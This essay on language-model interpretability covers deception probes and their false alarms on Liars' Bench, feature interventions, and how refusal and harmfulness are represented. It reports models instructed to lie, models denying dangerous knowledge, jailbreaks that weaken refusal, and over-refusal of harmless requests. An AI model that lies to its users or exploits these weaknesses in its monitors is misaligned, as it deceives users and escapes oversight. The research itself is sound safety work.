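Unlike an autoencoder, a probe starts from a property that researchers have already named. To build a deception probe, they label a set of responses honest or deceptive and record the network's activations h on each one. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the deceptive responses and low for the honest ones. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

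Such probes can work very well in some settings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that one of their methods separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly. They asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and read the activations at that point.

Moustafa and colleagues tested this method and several others on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. They used Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. In one part, the model is told to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. The other two put the model in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. In one of these, it gives an answer that contradicts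 what it otherwise believes, and in the other, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

They report two measures. Recall is the share of lies that the probe flags. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Neither is a false-alarm rate, but we can use them to work out a minimum. Suppose the probe flags a share r of the lies and a share f of the honest responses. Every flagged lie scores higher than every unflagged honest response, so

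AUROC ≥ r × (1 − f), which means f ≥ 1 − AUROC / r

The table gives the results for a standard probe two thirds of the way through the network.

| What the model lies about | AUROC | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 99% | 15% |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | No minimum |
| Answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% | 59% |
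| Knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0% | No minimum |

In the third test, the probe flagged most of the honest answers. In the fourth, it scored an honest response higher than a lie 87% of the time. One guess is that the probe responded partly to danger, since the honest response in that test may be an admission that the model knows how to do something dangerous. Whatever the reason, the probe clearly wasn't measuring deception as the benchmark defines it.

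The follow-up question didn't transfer well either. When the researchers read the activations a fifth of the way through the network, this method flagged every lie in the first test, but its AUROC was 0.54, so it must also have flagged at least 46% of the honest responses. Neither more flexible probes nor training on an autoencoder's latents helped consistently.

Even a probe with the best of these results would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, and a probe caught 99% of the deceptive ones and flagged 15% of the rest, only about 1 alarm in 150 would be correct. The benchmark's honest responses are probably harder to classify correctly than ordinary conversation, so the false alarm rate in everyday use might be much lower. But an operator couldn't infer from a low rate on ordinary conversation how the probe would respond to fiction, role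 play or mistakes.

### Role play, fiction and honest mistakes

Part of the difficulty is deciding which of these cases count as deception. The benchmark classifies a model as lying if it has instructions to convince a user that it is human. Others might call this role play, especially if the user had set up the game. The probe's 99% success rate in the first test would then be the rate at which it fires on benign role play.

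The same problem arises when a model writes a story in which a character says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The sentence contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true, but it isn't meant to mislead the reader. A deception probe that fires on it is wrong if deception requires an intention to mislead, but not if deception only requires contradicting one's own beliefs.

Moustafa and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for often confusing a lack of knowledge with deception. Liars' Bench tries to avoid this by first establishing what the model believes. If researchers instead label every false answer deceptive, they train the probe to fire on honest mistakes too.

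Labelling responses by the model's instructions can cause the same confusion. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements either truthfully or incorrectly. With simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one, so it could usually follow either instruction. With statements joined by "or", it was right 52% and 54% of the time, respectively. It could barely do this task, so many of its wrong answers under the deceptive instruction were probably mistakes, but a probe trained with the instructions as labels would classify them as lies.

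Long and colleagues also looked for latents whose average activation changed most between the two instructions. A latent found this way might represent deception, but it might instead represent the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", which appeared only in the deceptive prompt, or the operation of reversing an answer. We could test this by adding prompts that contain the same words but ask for the truth, such as "dishonest assistants would assess this incorrectly, but you must be truthful". If the latent fired on these prompts too, the label "deception" would be doubtful, though the latent might still represent the idea of deception without applying it to the model's own answer.

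### A probe's errors and the model's errors

A probe is wrong when its output disagrees with its labels or with the property the labellers had in mind. Moustafa and colleagues compared three kinds of deception (fabrication, omission and exaggeration) and found that the choice of training data changed how well probes detected lies. If a company decides that omissions don't count as deception, a probe that fires on one becomes wrong, even though the network and its activations haven't changed.

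Different descriptions of the labels can also fit the same training set. Under the truthful instruction, Llama's answer to a simple statement is nearly always correct, so the label "true" could mean either that the statement is true or that the model is about to answer "True". Under the deceptive instruction, the two descriptions give different labels about 90% of the time. If a probe then reads "true" for a false statement, the reading is wrong about the statement but probably right about the coming answer. Long and colleagues found that probes could predict the model's answer under either instruction, so both descriptions are plausible.

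A probe can misfire without the model being mistaken. The network produces the activations, but researchers choose the probe's weights w and constant b, and later layers normally don't receive its output. A threat probe could fire on "how do I kill this process?" because it weights violent verbs too heavily, even if the model's own threat feature is inactive and the model answers normally. The probe can also be right when the model is wrong. If its labelled examples included enough software questions, it could learn not to fire on them even though the model still refused them.

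A probe's false alarm is evidence of an error in the model only if the probe has found a state that the model uses. High accuracy doesn't show this, because activations contain a great deal of information that helps a probe but that the model may never use for the task.

### One table of counts, two contents

Suppose our feature passes all the tests we have considered. It appears in every training run, its match with threats isn't due to chance, and a single neuron fires on the same inputs. As before, it fires on 90 of the 100 threats and 200 of the 400 figures of speech. We can imagine two networks with exactly these results.

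In one network, the feature is a threat detector that wrongly fires on half of the figures of speech. In the other, it is a detector of violent wording that misses half of the figures of speech because their wording is milder. The first network has made 200 false alarms and the second has made none. But the two features fire on the same inputs with the same strength, so every statistic we calculate from the firings is identical. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. With ten times as many inputs, we would expect the feature in each network to fire on about 900 threats and 2,000 figures of speech.

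Testing the feature on new kinds of input, such as veiled threats without violent words, would tell us more but might not settle what its content is. If the feature fired on these threats, someone who thinks its content is *violent wording* could broaden that to *violent or menacing language*, and the 200 firings would still be correct. If it didn't fire, someone who thinks its content is *threat* could say that it misses veiled threats, just as it missed 10 of the other threats.

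Counts of firings also don't show whether the network applied the concept to anything, because they don't include what the network did next.

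## Experiments that change features inside a model

Researchers can study how a network uses a feature by changing the feature while the network is running and observing how the output changes. This can distinguish the two imagined networks with identical firing counts. Suppose that switching the feature off in the first network stops the chatbot from refusing requests for threats, while in the second it only makes words such as "dead" less probable. The first feature then has a consumer that works properly only when there is a threat, while the second has one that works properly whenever the wording is violent. A theory that bases content on use therefore gives a reason to count 200 errors in the first network and none in the second.

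### Ablation, steering and interchange

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a feature's contribution. For a latent with strength f(x) and direction d, the researcher subtracts f(x)d from the network's activations and lets the later layers run. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted from the network's weights which word each latent would affect most, then ablated 100 latents in each of several layers of two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the latent changed the predicted word's score more than removing a comparison latent of equal size at the same position. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the tested latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison latents. A drop of 0.8 makes a word about 2.2 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same.

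These effects are clear, but Liu and Deng tested each latent on the passage that activates it most. We can't infer that weaker activations, which tend to fit their labels less well, matter as much.

A latent involves two directions, one that determines which activations switch it on and another that it adds to the activations when it is on. In Llama 3.1, latents in early layers correspond mostly to words in the input, and latents in late layers to words in the output. A label based on activating passages describes only the first direction. Neander would look for the latent's content in the first direction, while Millikan would look at how later layers use the second.

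Steering is the reverse of ablation. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, or holds the feature at a high value, on text that wouldn't normally activate the feature. If a chatbot then refuses to give a cake recipe, the feature can cause refusals. But a network may behave strangely when its activations are far outside their usual range, so a careful researcher also adds random vectors of the same length for comparison.

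An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces. The researcher records a state during a run on one input and inserts it during a run on another. For example, we could take the threat feature's activation from "how do I kill this process?" and insert it while the chatbot processes a recipe request, then do the same with the activation from a ransom note. If both make the chatbot refuse equally often, the later layers don't use this feature to tell the question from the ransom note.

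Changing a model's activations can show that they affect its behavior, which a correlation alone can't. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare two iron filings, one magnetized, that look alike until someone brings a magnet near them. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, interventions and counterfactuals. If activations in some layer predict refusals, we can decode refusals from that layer, but something earlier may cause both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusals under the conditions tested. They still may not be the whole mechanism, and they may not have the same effect on a new kind of prompt.

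A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether the chatbot would have answered this programmer if the feature had been inactive. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of this difficulty disappears for a network because we can rerun it on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and switch the feature off. It is still hard to know whether we switched off only the detection of a threat.

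### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these experiments into tests of what a network represents. A pattern of activations represents a property, she proposes, if it meets three criteria:

1. the activations carry information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
3. the activations could misrepresent the property.

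In one hypothetical example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb.

To test the first criterion, the researcher trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry at least some information about parts of speech.

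For the second criterion, the researcher changes the activations so that the probe becomes less certain about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding requires the change to make every successful and plausible probe less certain, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. In practice, this means training several probes. Harding also requires the change to leave the readings of probes for other properties roughly as they were. The output has to get worse in a relevant way. Suppose a model is predicting the verb after "the man with the children" and favors "is". If the change makes "is" and "are" equally likely, the model was probably using information about singular and plural. If the prediction switches to "was", the change has affected something else.

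To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activations so that the probes' readings move towards the truth, again without disturbing other properties. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence once its activations mark "waltzes" as a noun, the original activations misrepresented the word. Activations that carry no information about parts of speech can't misrepresent the word in this way, because they don't represent its part of speech at all.

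Suppose the chatbot refuses to answer "how do I kill this process?". We lower the reading for threats and leave the reading for violent wording unchanged. If the chatbot now answers, its activations had probably misrepresented the question as a threat. If it keeps refusing until we lower the reading for violent wording, the refusal depended on the wording. If we can't change one reading without changing the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of the two properties the network represents.

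Harding uses her safeguards to criticize iterative null-space projection, a common method for removing information. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect a property, deletes everything in the activations that the probe responds to, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. Harding objects that later layers may decode the property nonlinearly, so the network may still be using it even if the output doesn't change. The method's inventors found that a nonlinear probe could still read the property after the deletion. She also objects that the deletion can remove information about other properties, so if the output does change, the network may have been using one of those.

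A two-dimensional example shows the second fault. Let the threat probe's direction be (1, 0) and the violent-wording probe's direction be (0.8, 0.6). The question about the process produces activations of (5, 2), so it scores 5 for threat and 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 for violent wording. Projection sets the first activation to zero, which lowers the threat score to 0 and the wording score to 1.2. If the chatbot stops refusing, either change could be the reason.

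A more selective intervention moves the activations at a right angle to the wording direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, −0.8) gives (3.8, 3.6), which lowers the threat score to 3.8 and leaves the wording score at 5.2. Harding's test needs only a partial reduction like this one. Lowering the threat score to zero would mean moving the activations more than four times as far, which might take them outside their usual range. Harding still thinks that projection can provide coarse evidence of use.

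Harding is also cautious about using interchange interventions to find misrepresentation. If we replace the state of a component in BERT for one sentence with its state for another, we have to assume that the component represented the second sentence correctly. We also learn what happens when the component is in the state produced by the second sentence, which may differ from what would have happened if it had represented the first sentence correctly.

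Chalmers objects to the third criterion on other grounds. He thinks the possibility of misrepresentation is a test for theories of content and doesn't help determine what a state represents. If the threat feature's content is *threat*, it can misrepresent by firing on a figure of speech, and if its content is *violent wording*, it can misrepresent by firing on a cake recipe. Both contents meet the criterion, which excludes only contents that make error impossible, such as *whatever makes this feature fire*.

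Harding could accept much of this, since she calls the criteria building blocks for a theory and says that they leave the determinacy of content largely open. Her intervention also goes beyond confirming that error is possible and tests for an error on a particular input. But the researcher has to supply the property, the true answer and the task that determines which output is better. On a children's site that bans violent language, refusing the programmer may have been the better output, in which case the same intervention would make the output worse and reveal no error.

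### Following an error through a circuit

Causal abstraction offers a way to choose the property by first working out which algorithm the network carries out. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists give to children and apes. There are two pairs of objects, for example two shapes and two faces. The answer is yes if both pairs are the same or both pairs are different. A simple circuit solves the task with four inputs, two intermediate variables and one output:

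B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

If A₃ and A₄ stand for the expressions on the two faces, then B₂ has the content "the two faces have the same expression". We can make B₂ wrong and see what happens.

| Run | Shapes (A₁, A₂) | Faces (A₃, A₄) | B₁ | B₂ | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
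| B₂ set to 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ and B₂ set to 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When we set B₂ to 0, it misrepresents two smiling faces as different, and C gives the wrong answer. When we set both variables to 0, the two errors cancel and C is right again. A correct output therefore doesn't guarantee that the internal states that produced it are correct.

How C uses the variables doesn't fully determine their content either. If B₁ and B₂ both used 1 for "different" and 0 for "same", C would give the same answer on every input. We know that 1 means "same" only because of how B₂ depends on A₃ and A₄. To determine a state's content, we therefore need to know its causes as well as its effects.

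A trained network doesn't come with a variable labelled B₂. The researcher has to propose a map τ that translates states of the network into values of the circuit's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the maps cover,

τ(result of running the network with i) = result of running the circuit with ω(i)

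If the circuit describes the network correctly, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the circuit. Researchers usually check this with interchange interventions. For example, they might run the network on a case where the items in each pair match, but insert the state that corresponds to B₂ from a run in which the faces differed. The circuit's output would change from 1 to 0, so the network's should too. In earlier work on this task, Geiger and colleagues could not match groups of neurons in a trained network to the circuit's variables, but they succeeded once they rotated the activation space and looked at directions instead of neurons.

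### Why prefer the less accurate algorithm?

Trained networks often match a simple algorithm on most inputs but not all. We can see what this does to the idea of error by adapting a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard build by hand. Let the inputs be levels of brightness between 0 and 1, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences within the two pairs. The network calculates

|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂)

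and answers "no match" if the result is above zero, and "match" otherwise. If neither pair differs, the result is 0 and the network correctly answers "match". If only one pair differs, the result is slightly above zero, and "no match" is correct. If both pairs differ by similar amounts, the result is negative, and "match" is correct again.

But suppose the values in the first pair differ by 1 and those in the second by only 0.001. Both pairs contain different values, so the answer should be "match". The result is 0.999 − 0.99099, or about 0.008, so the network answers "no match". It seems natural to say that the network answers wrongly because it has misrepresented two slightly different levels of brightness as the same.

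However, another algorithm describes the network perfectly. It treats the two levels in a pair as the same if they are identical or differ by less than 1/199 of the difference in the other pair. Under this algorithm, the internal state was correct.

Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that the difficulty is general. Whenever a network deviates from a simple algorithm on some input, we can write a new algorithm that includes the deviation and fits the network exactly. By their definition, the network strictly speaking implements the new algorithm, not the simple one. The deviation is an error only if we have grounds for preferring the simpler, less accurate model. This is the disjunction problem again. They suggest three kinds of grounds for that preference.

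One is simplicity. The exact algorithm for the small network has to compare each pair with the other before it can classify either, which makes it more complicated. They also cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions.

We can test this on the threat feature by counting the bits needed to record which of the 10,000 inputs make it fire. A plain list takes about 1,890 bits. Starting from "it fires on threats" and listing the exceptions takes about 1,450, while starting from "it fires on violent wording" takes only about 490. *Whatever makes this feature fire* saves nothing, because we would still have to list those inputs. Preferring simple descriptions therefore rules out this content, which made error impossible. Mutual information alone could not rule it out. But the same preference also favours *violent wording* over *threat*, and on that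 reading the feature is right about the frozen program and wrong when it stays silent on other violent wording. We can therefore treat scattered mismatches as errors, but not regular ones that a short rule can cover, such as false alarms about the word "kill".

Prediction seems a better reason to prefer an approximate algorithm. If a child uses the simple circuit to solve the task with shapes and faces, and can tell up from down, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An algorithm that records every slip the child has made so far gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located causal variables in language models and used them to predict how the models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

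Yet a failed prediction can also change what we take a state to represent, so that the failure no longer counts as an error. If the child failed with arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within some limited domain. The state would then not be wrong about arrows, because its content wouldn't include them. We would have to decide how many failures it takes to show that a state has narrower content, rather than that it is sometimes wrong.

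We also can't use prediction to choose between *threat* and *violent wording* on our 10,000 inputs, because each mismatches the feature's firing on 210 of them. Changing the mixture of inputs wouldn't help, since the feature fires on exactly half of the figures of speech.

The remaining reason to treat the simple algorithm as the standard is correction, an idea from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. If the larger system treats a response as an error and tends to fix it, the algorithm describes what the system is moving towards. Correction looks like the most promising way to find a standard that belongs to the system, because simplicity and prediction depend partly on what we want to explain.

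### Maps that fit any algorithm

All of this assumes that we can tell which algorithms fit a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if we put no limits on the map from activations to an algorithm's variables, any network counts as implementing any algorithm with the same outputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activations and compute whatever value the algorithm needs.

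They confirmed this experimentally. In one task, a language model has to work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With their maps, every interchange intervention gave the result expected from the algorithm, even in a model with random weights that couldn't do the task. On the same-or-different task, flexible maps achieved this for over 80% of interventions in random networks.

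This makes it too easy to remove an error or create one. Suppose one algorithm produces the chatbot's refusals by detecting violent wording, and another produces them from the length of the message and a long list of special cases. Perfect maps could exist for both algorithms, and the interventions would support both.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements all of these algorithms, since each map would in principle let us control it, but they deny that every one explains what the network does. A map that looks up inputs one by one won't help us predict what the network does with a new input, so they look for states that are native to how the system works. Researchers mostly use linear maps, partly because later layers can easily use information stored linearly.

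Sutter and colleagues think this leaves a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if we allow all maps, we can't learn anything from a good fit. The risk of missing information may be modest for language models. Researchers have found clearly nonlinear codes in small networks that repeat sequences, but Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a nonlinear code.

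In the experiments, the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training went on. We can therefore test a "threat" variable that a map finds in a trained chatbot by checking whether an equally simple map finds one in a copy with random weights. If it does, the variable probably comes from the map rather than the chatbot.

### A familiar name without a known answer

Interventions have uncovered what looks like a real case of features activating when they shouldn't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, sometimes invents facts about people. By default, a question activates features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress these. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked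 about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they increased the activation of the features for known answers on the Batkin question, Claude replied that he plays chess.

Something similar happens without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although Claude apparently couldn't recall a paper he had written.

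The broad content for these features is *familiar name*, which would make them right about Karpathy, while the narrow content is *known answer*, which would mean they misfired. Downstream use favours the narrow content, because suppressing a refusal serves its purpose only when the model can answer the question, and a familiar name is only a sign that it can. Steering on the Batkin question shows that later parts of the network do use the features to suppress refusals. To apply Harding's test of misrepresentation, we would turn the features down on the Karpathy question and check whether Claude says that it doesn't know.

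As with the threat feature, we might judge these features differently if other parts of the model also use them, for example to help Claude write about famous people in a suitable tone. The features might then be correct, and the error would be in the connection that uses familiarity as a stand-in for knowledge.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. When they removed it, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. These results show that the direction affects refusal, but not that it represents harmfulness. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program has therefore not necessarily mistaken the question for a harmful one.

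Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this conclusion may be wrong. At the end of the user's request, the models' activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while just before the reply they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmless requests that the models refused tended to group with the other harmless requests at the earlier position.

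Interventions supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models classify harmless requests as harmful when asked about them. Steering along the refusal direction made models refuse requests without a matching change in how they classified them. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

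The harmfulness state affects the model's answers about harm, and this downstream use favours the narrow content *harmful request* over *alarming wording*. In the typical false refusal, this state was correct, and something went wrong between it and the reply. The refusal state may not describe the request or its wording. It works more like an instruction to decline, which can be inappropriate but not false.

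These results are about groups of requests, so a model could still represent a particular question about a frozen program as harmful. But they show that a refusal alone is poor evidence that a model has misrepresented the request, so a researcher has to look for the error at each stage.

### Clinical hazards that a probe can read

In the two previous cases, interventions revealed how a network uses a state. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) could read a property from a model's activations but could do little by changing them. They gave language models 400 descriptions of patients, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages. Doctors judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of these hazards in its replies, yet a linear probe on its activations ranked a hazardous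 case above a benign one 98% of the time.

Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. That exaggerates the gap, because it subtracts the share of hazards the model detected from a measure of how well a probe ranks pairs of cases. They also identified hazards in the replies by searching for keywords, which missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share detected from 45% to 73%, so the model had detected about 40 of the 79 hazards it was counted as missing.

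The probe might also have learned to recognize where a case came from, because 66% of the physician's cases were hazardous, compared with only 6% of the real messages. A probe that recognized nothing else would still score 83%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even if all of the probe's mistakes were on pairs of cases the physician wrote, it would have ranked about 93% of those pairs correctly. The activations seem to carry information about hazards, at least in cases like the physician's.

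The researchers then tried to correct the replies. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computations through thousands of labelled concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard latents to their level in detected cases (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
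| Steering from missed towards detected hazards, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same steering, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, the hazard concepts had no more effect than random ones, so we can infer little from their labels about what they do. Changing 20 of Qwen's latents had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, which is possible. The intervention may also have been too weak, since changing random latents had no effect either and the crude autoencoder kept an average of 1,455 latents active on each token.

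Only strong steering produced a clear net gain, and it used the difference between detected and missed hazards. That direction only partly overlaps with the difference between hazards and benign cases, with a cosine of 0.50, where 1 would mean identical directions. The state that matters for the reply may therefore be closer to *this calls for urgent advice* than to *this is a hazard*.

Downstream use therefore doesn't settle whether the state that the probe reads represents *hazard* or something broader, such as *alarming medical language*. The information meets Harding's first criterion, but the study doesn't show that the model uses it, which is her second. If nothing later in the network uses the state, then it has no content under Millikan's theory, and it would be wrong to say that the model knew about the hazards and failed to act. But a failed intervention doesn't prove that nothing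 uses the state, because the researchers may have changed the wrong directions or too few layers.

Qwen also flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases as hazards. The interventions aimed to correct missed hazards, so they don't show whether a misfiring hazard state caused these false alarms. Researchers could test this by lowering the hazard reading on those 40 cases, leaving the readings for other medical properties unchanged, and checking whether the model stops recommending urgent care.

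## Whether the system corrects the firing

Tests like these rely on a researcher to decide which reply would have been better. We might instead get a standard from the system itself by checking whether it corrects the firing. People who mistake a cow for a horse usually notice when they get closer and stop treating it as a horse. If something in a network similarly undid the threat feature's response to "how do I kill this process?", we would have a reason to call the response an exception to a simple rule rather than part of a more complicated one.

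### Content as the target of revision

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) bases a theory of content on this idea. Buckner starts by arguing that backward-looking theories, especially Dretske's, can't give a state definite content and also leave room for error. If a state means whatever was present every time it occurred during learning, its content is definite, but it can be wrong only in a new environment. Real learners make mistakes throughout their training and may go on improving for decades, so there is no error-free period that could fix the content. If a looser correlation is enough, mistakes during learning are possible, but a bird's prey-catching state could mean *fly*, *prey* or *small dark speck*, since all of these correlate with being fed.

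The same choice arises for the threat feature. The strict version gives it the content *violent wording*, so none of its firings is an error. The looser version also allows *threat* but doesn't determine which of the two is the content. This objection is fair against theories that rely on correlation alone, but weaker against theories based on which firings led training to keep a feature.

On Buckner's account, a state's content depends on how learning would change the state. Some systems learn by predicting their next input and changing themselves to reduce the difference between the prediction and what arrives. Suppose a state N in such a system currently responds to a cluster of cues F in an environment E. N's content is the property F⁺ that properly working error correction would most probably make N track better in E, if it changed N at all.

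For example, suppose a plastic decoy activates an animal's "duck" state. The animal has learned that ducks quack and have feathers, so it expects both. Neither appears, so the prediction fails, and the animal may give more weight to quacking in future. Nobody has to tell the animal that the object was a decoy, and it doesn't need to know where its revisions will end, so the theory isn't circular and doesn't require the future to influence the present. A revision can itself be wrong, in which case it leads to more failed predictions and tends not to last.

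Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so it is hard to explain from her past responses alone why her concept means *cat* and not *cat or tiger*. Buckner answers that she will very probably learn to separate them, and that her concept already means *cat* while she is learning. This also answers Fodor's objection about the student who would have mistaken a fox for a dog both before and after graduation. By contrast, a frog that snaps at pellets for the rest of its life never improves, so its state has no content of this kind, though it may have some simpler kind.

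To apply this to the threat feature, we would ask how further learning would change the inputs on which it fires.

| What the feature would come to fire on | Content | Errors it makes now |
|---|---|---|
| Threats only | Threat | 200 false firings, 10 omissions |
| All violently worded inputs | Violent wording | 210 omissions |
| Figures of speech only | Figurative violence | 90 false firings, 200 omissions |

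Learning could also split the feature into two features, one for threats and one for figures of speech. Buckner accepts that a state may lie midway between two contents in this way.

A different test comes from an experiment on ravens, which guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven is watching. Researchers taught ravens to spy on food through a peephole. The ravens later guarded their own food when the peephole was open and they could hear another raven, although they couldn't see one. Buckner concludes that they represent *being seen*, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze, because they could use the open peephole as a new sign of it. For the threat feature, we could train a model on stories in which gangsters send flowers before an attack. If the feature began to fire on "expect some flowers", which contains no violent words, that would support the claim that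 it represents *threat*.

Buckner assigns these contents to states of whole animals, and thinks more modest contents suit simple components such as the edge-detecting cells in early vision. Applying the theory to a single feature therefore extends it further than Buckner does, and a feature has no predictions separate from its network's.

### Bad predictions and later selection

A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the dialogue that brought the disjunction problem to interpretability, proposed that a horse state's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions. For example, someone who confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse is wrong, but someone who gives brown fur and black-and-white patches equal chances may just have a state that means *horse or cow at night*. The reader preferred this standard to an appeal to functions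 because we can be wrong about stars and comets, which may never have mattered to our ancestors' survival.

Another reader proposed that a response is a malfunction if selection later acts against it. Take a state that responds to horses but also to a cow at night. Its response to the cow is a malfunction if, for example, the cow kills the observer, or a friend points out the horns and the state never responds to such a cow again. If selection keeps favouring the response, the state is a horse-or-cow-at-night detector that is working correctly.

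To apply the prediction standard, we need to know how the threat feature changes the model's predictions. If it means *threat*, it should make a plea for mercy more probable after "how do I kill this process?", and "open the task manager" less probable. The model's loss on a word, measured here in bits, is higher when the model gave that word a lower probability. Suppose the next word is "open", and the model gives it a probability of 5% with the feature active and 40% with the feature switched off. The loss is 4.3 bits with the feature active and 1.3 bits with it off, so the firing made the prediction worse by 3 bits.

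The feature might instead lead to a hedged prediction. If the model gives a threat-like continuation a 31% probability when the feature fires, matching the share of threats among those cases, its average surprisal about which kind of text follows is 0.89 bits, the lowest possible using only the fact that the feature is active. If it gives a 90% probability, the average is 2.34 bits. The hedged prediction fits the content *violent wording* rather than *threat*, which fits the confident prediction.

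A single case can mislead. A real threat might end with "only joking, happy birthday", which a model would probably not predict even if it had classified the threat correctly, so it is better to average over many inputs of the same kind. Chatbots are harder to test because they write the next words themselves. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal is roughly what it predicted. Its predictions can fail only when someone else supplies text, as when the user replies, "I mean the program that has frozen." We could measure the probability the model assigned to that reply. If the probability was high even after a refusal, some part of the network had probably allowed for the harmless reading.

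Developers usually keep a chatbot's weights fixed while people use it, so an unexpected input in one conversation doesn't change how it responds to the next user. The system could still correct a mistaken firing in later layers, later in the same conversation, or when the developers resume training.

### Correction within a conversation

When a language model reads "kill" in our question, it hasn't yet read "process". The activations at "kill" can't reflect later words, and they don't change when those words arrive. A firing at "kill" may therefore be a reasonable guess, but a firing at the question mark is harder to justify because the model has read "process" by then.

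Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied what happens to such guesses, using sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers take "the deer" as the object of "hunted" until they reach "ran". After reading one of these sentences, language models were more likely to treat the noun in a new sentence as an object, as though the abandoned reading still had some influence. Averaged over 22 models, the effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

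To find the source of the effect, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence in which a comma prevented the misreading. This left 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left all of it. The models had processed the correction, but they still used the uncorrected activations at "the deer" when processing later text.

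The models also predicted later sentences with the same structure better, and the improvement tended to be larger when "ran" was more surprising. When Ding varied only the ending of the sentence, this relation appeared in three of five models. This adaptation resembles the learning in Buckner's theory because a failed prediction changes later ones, but the change lasts only while the sentence remains in the context.

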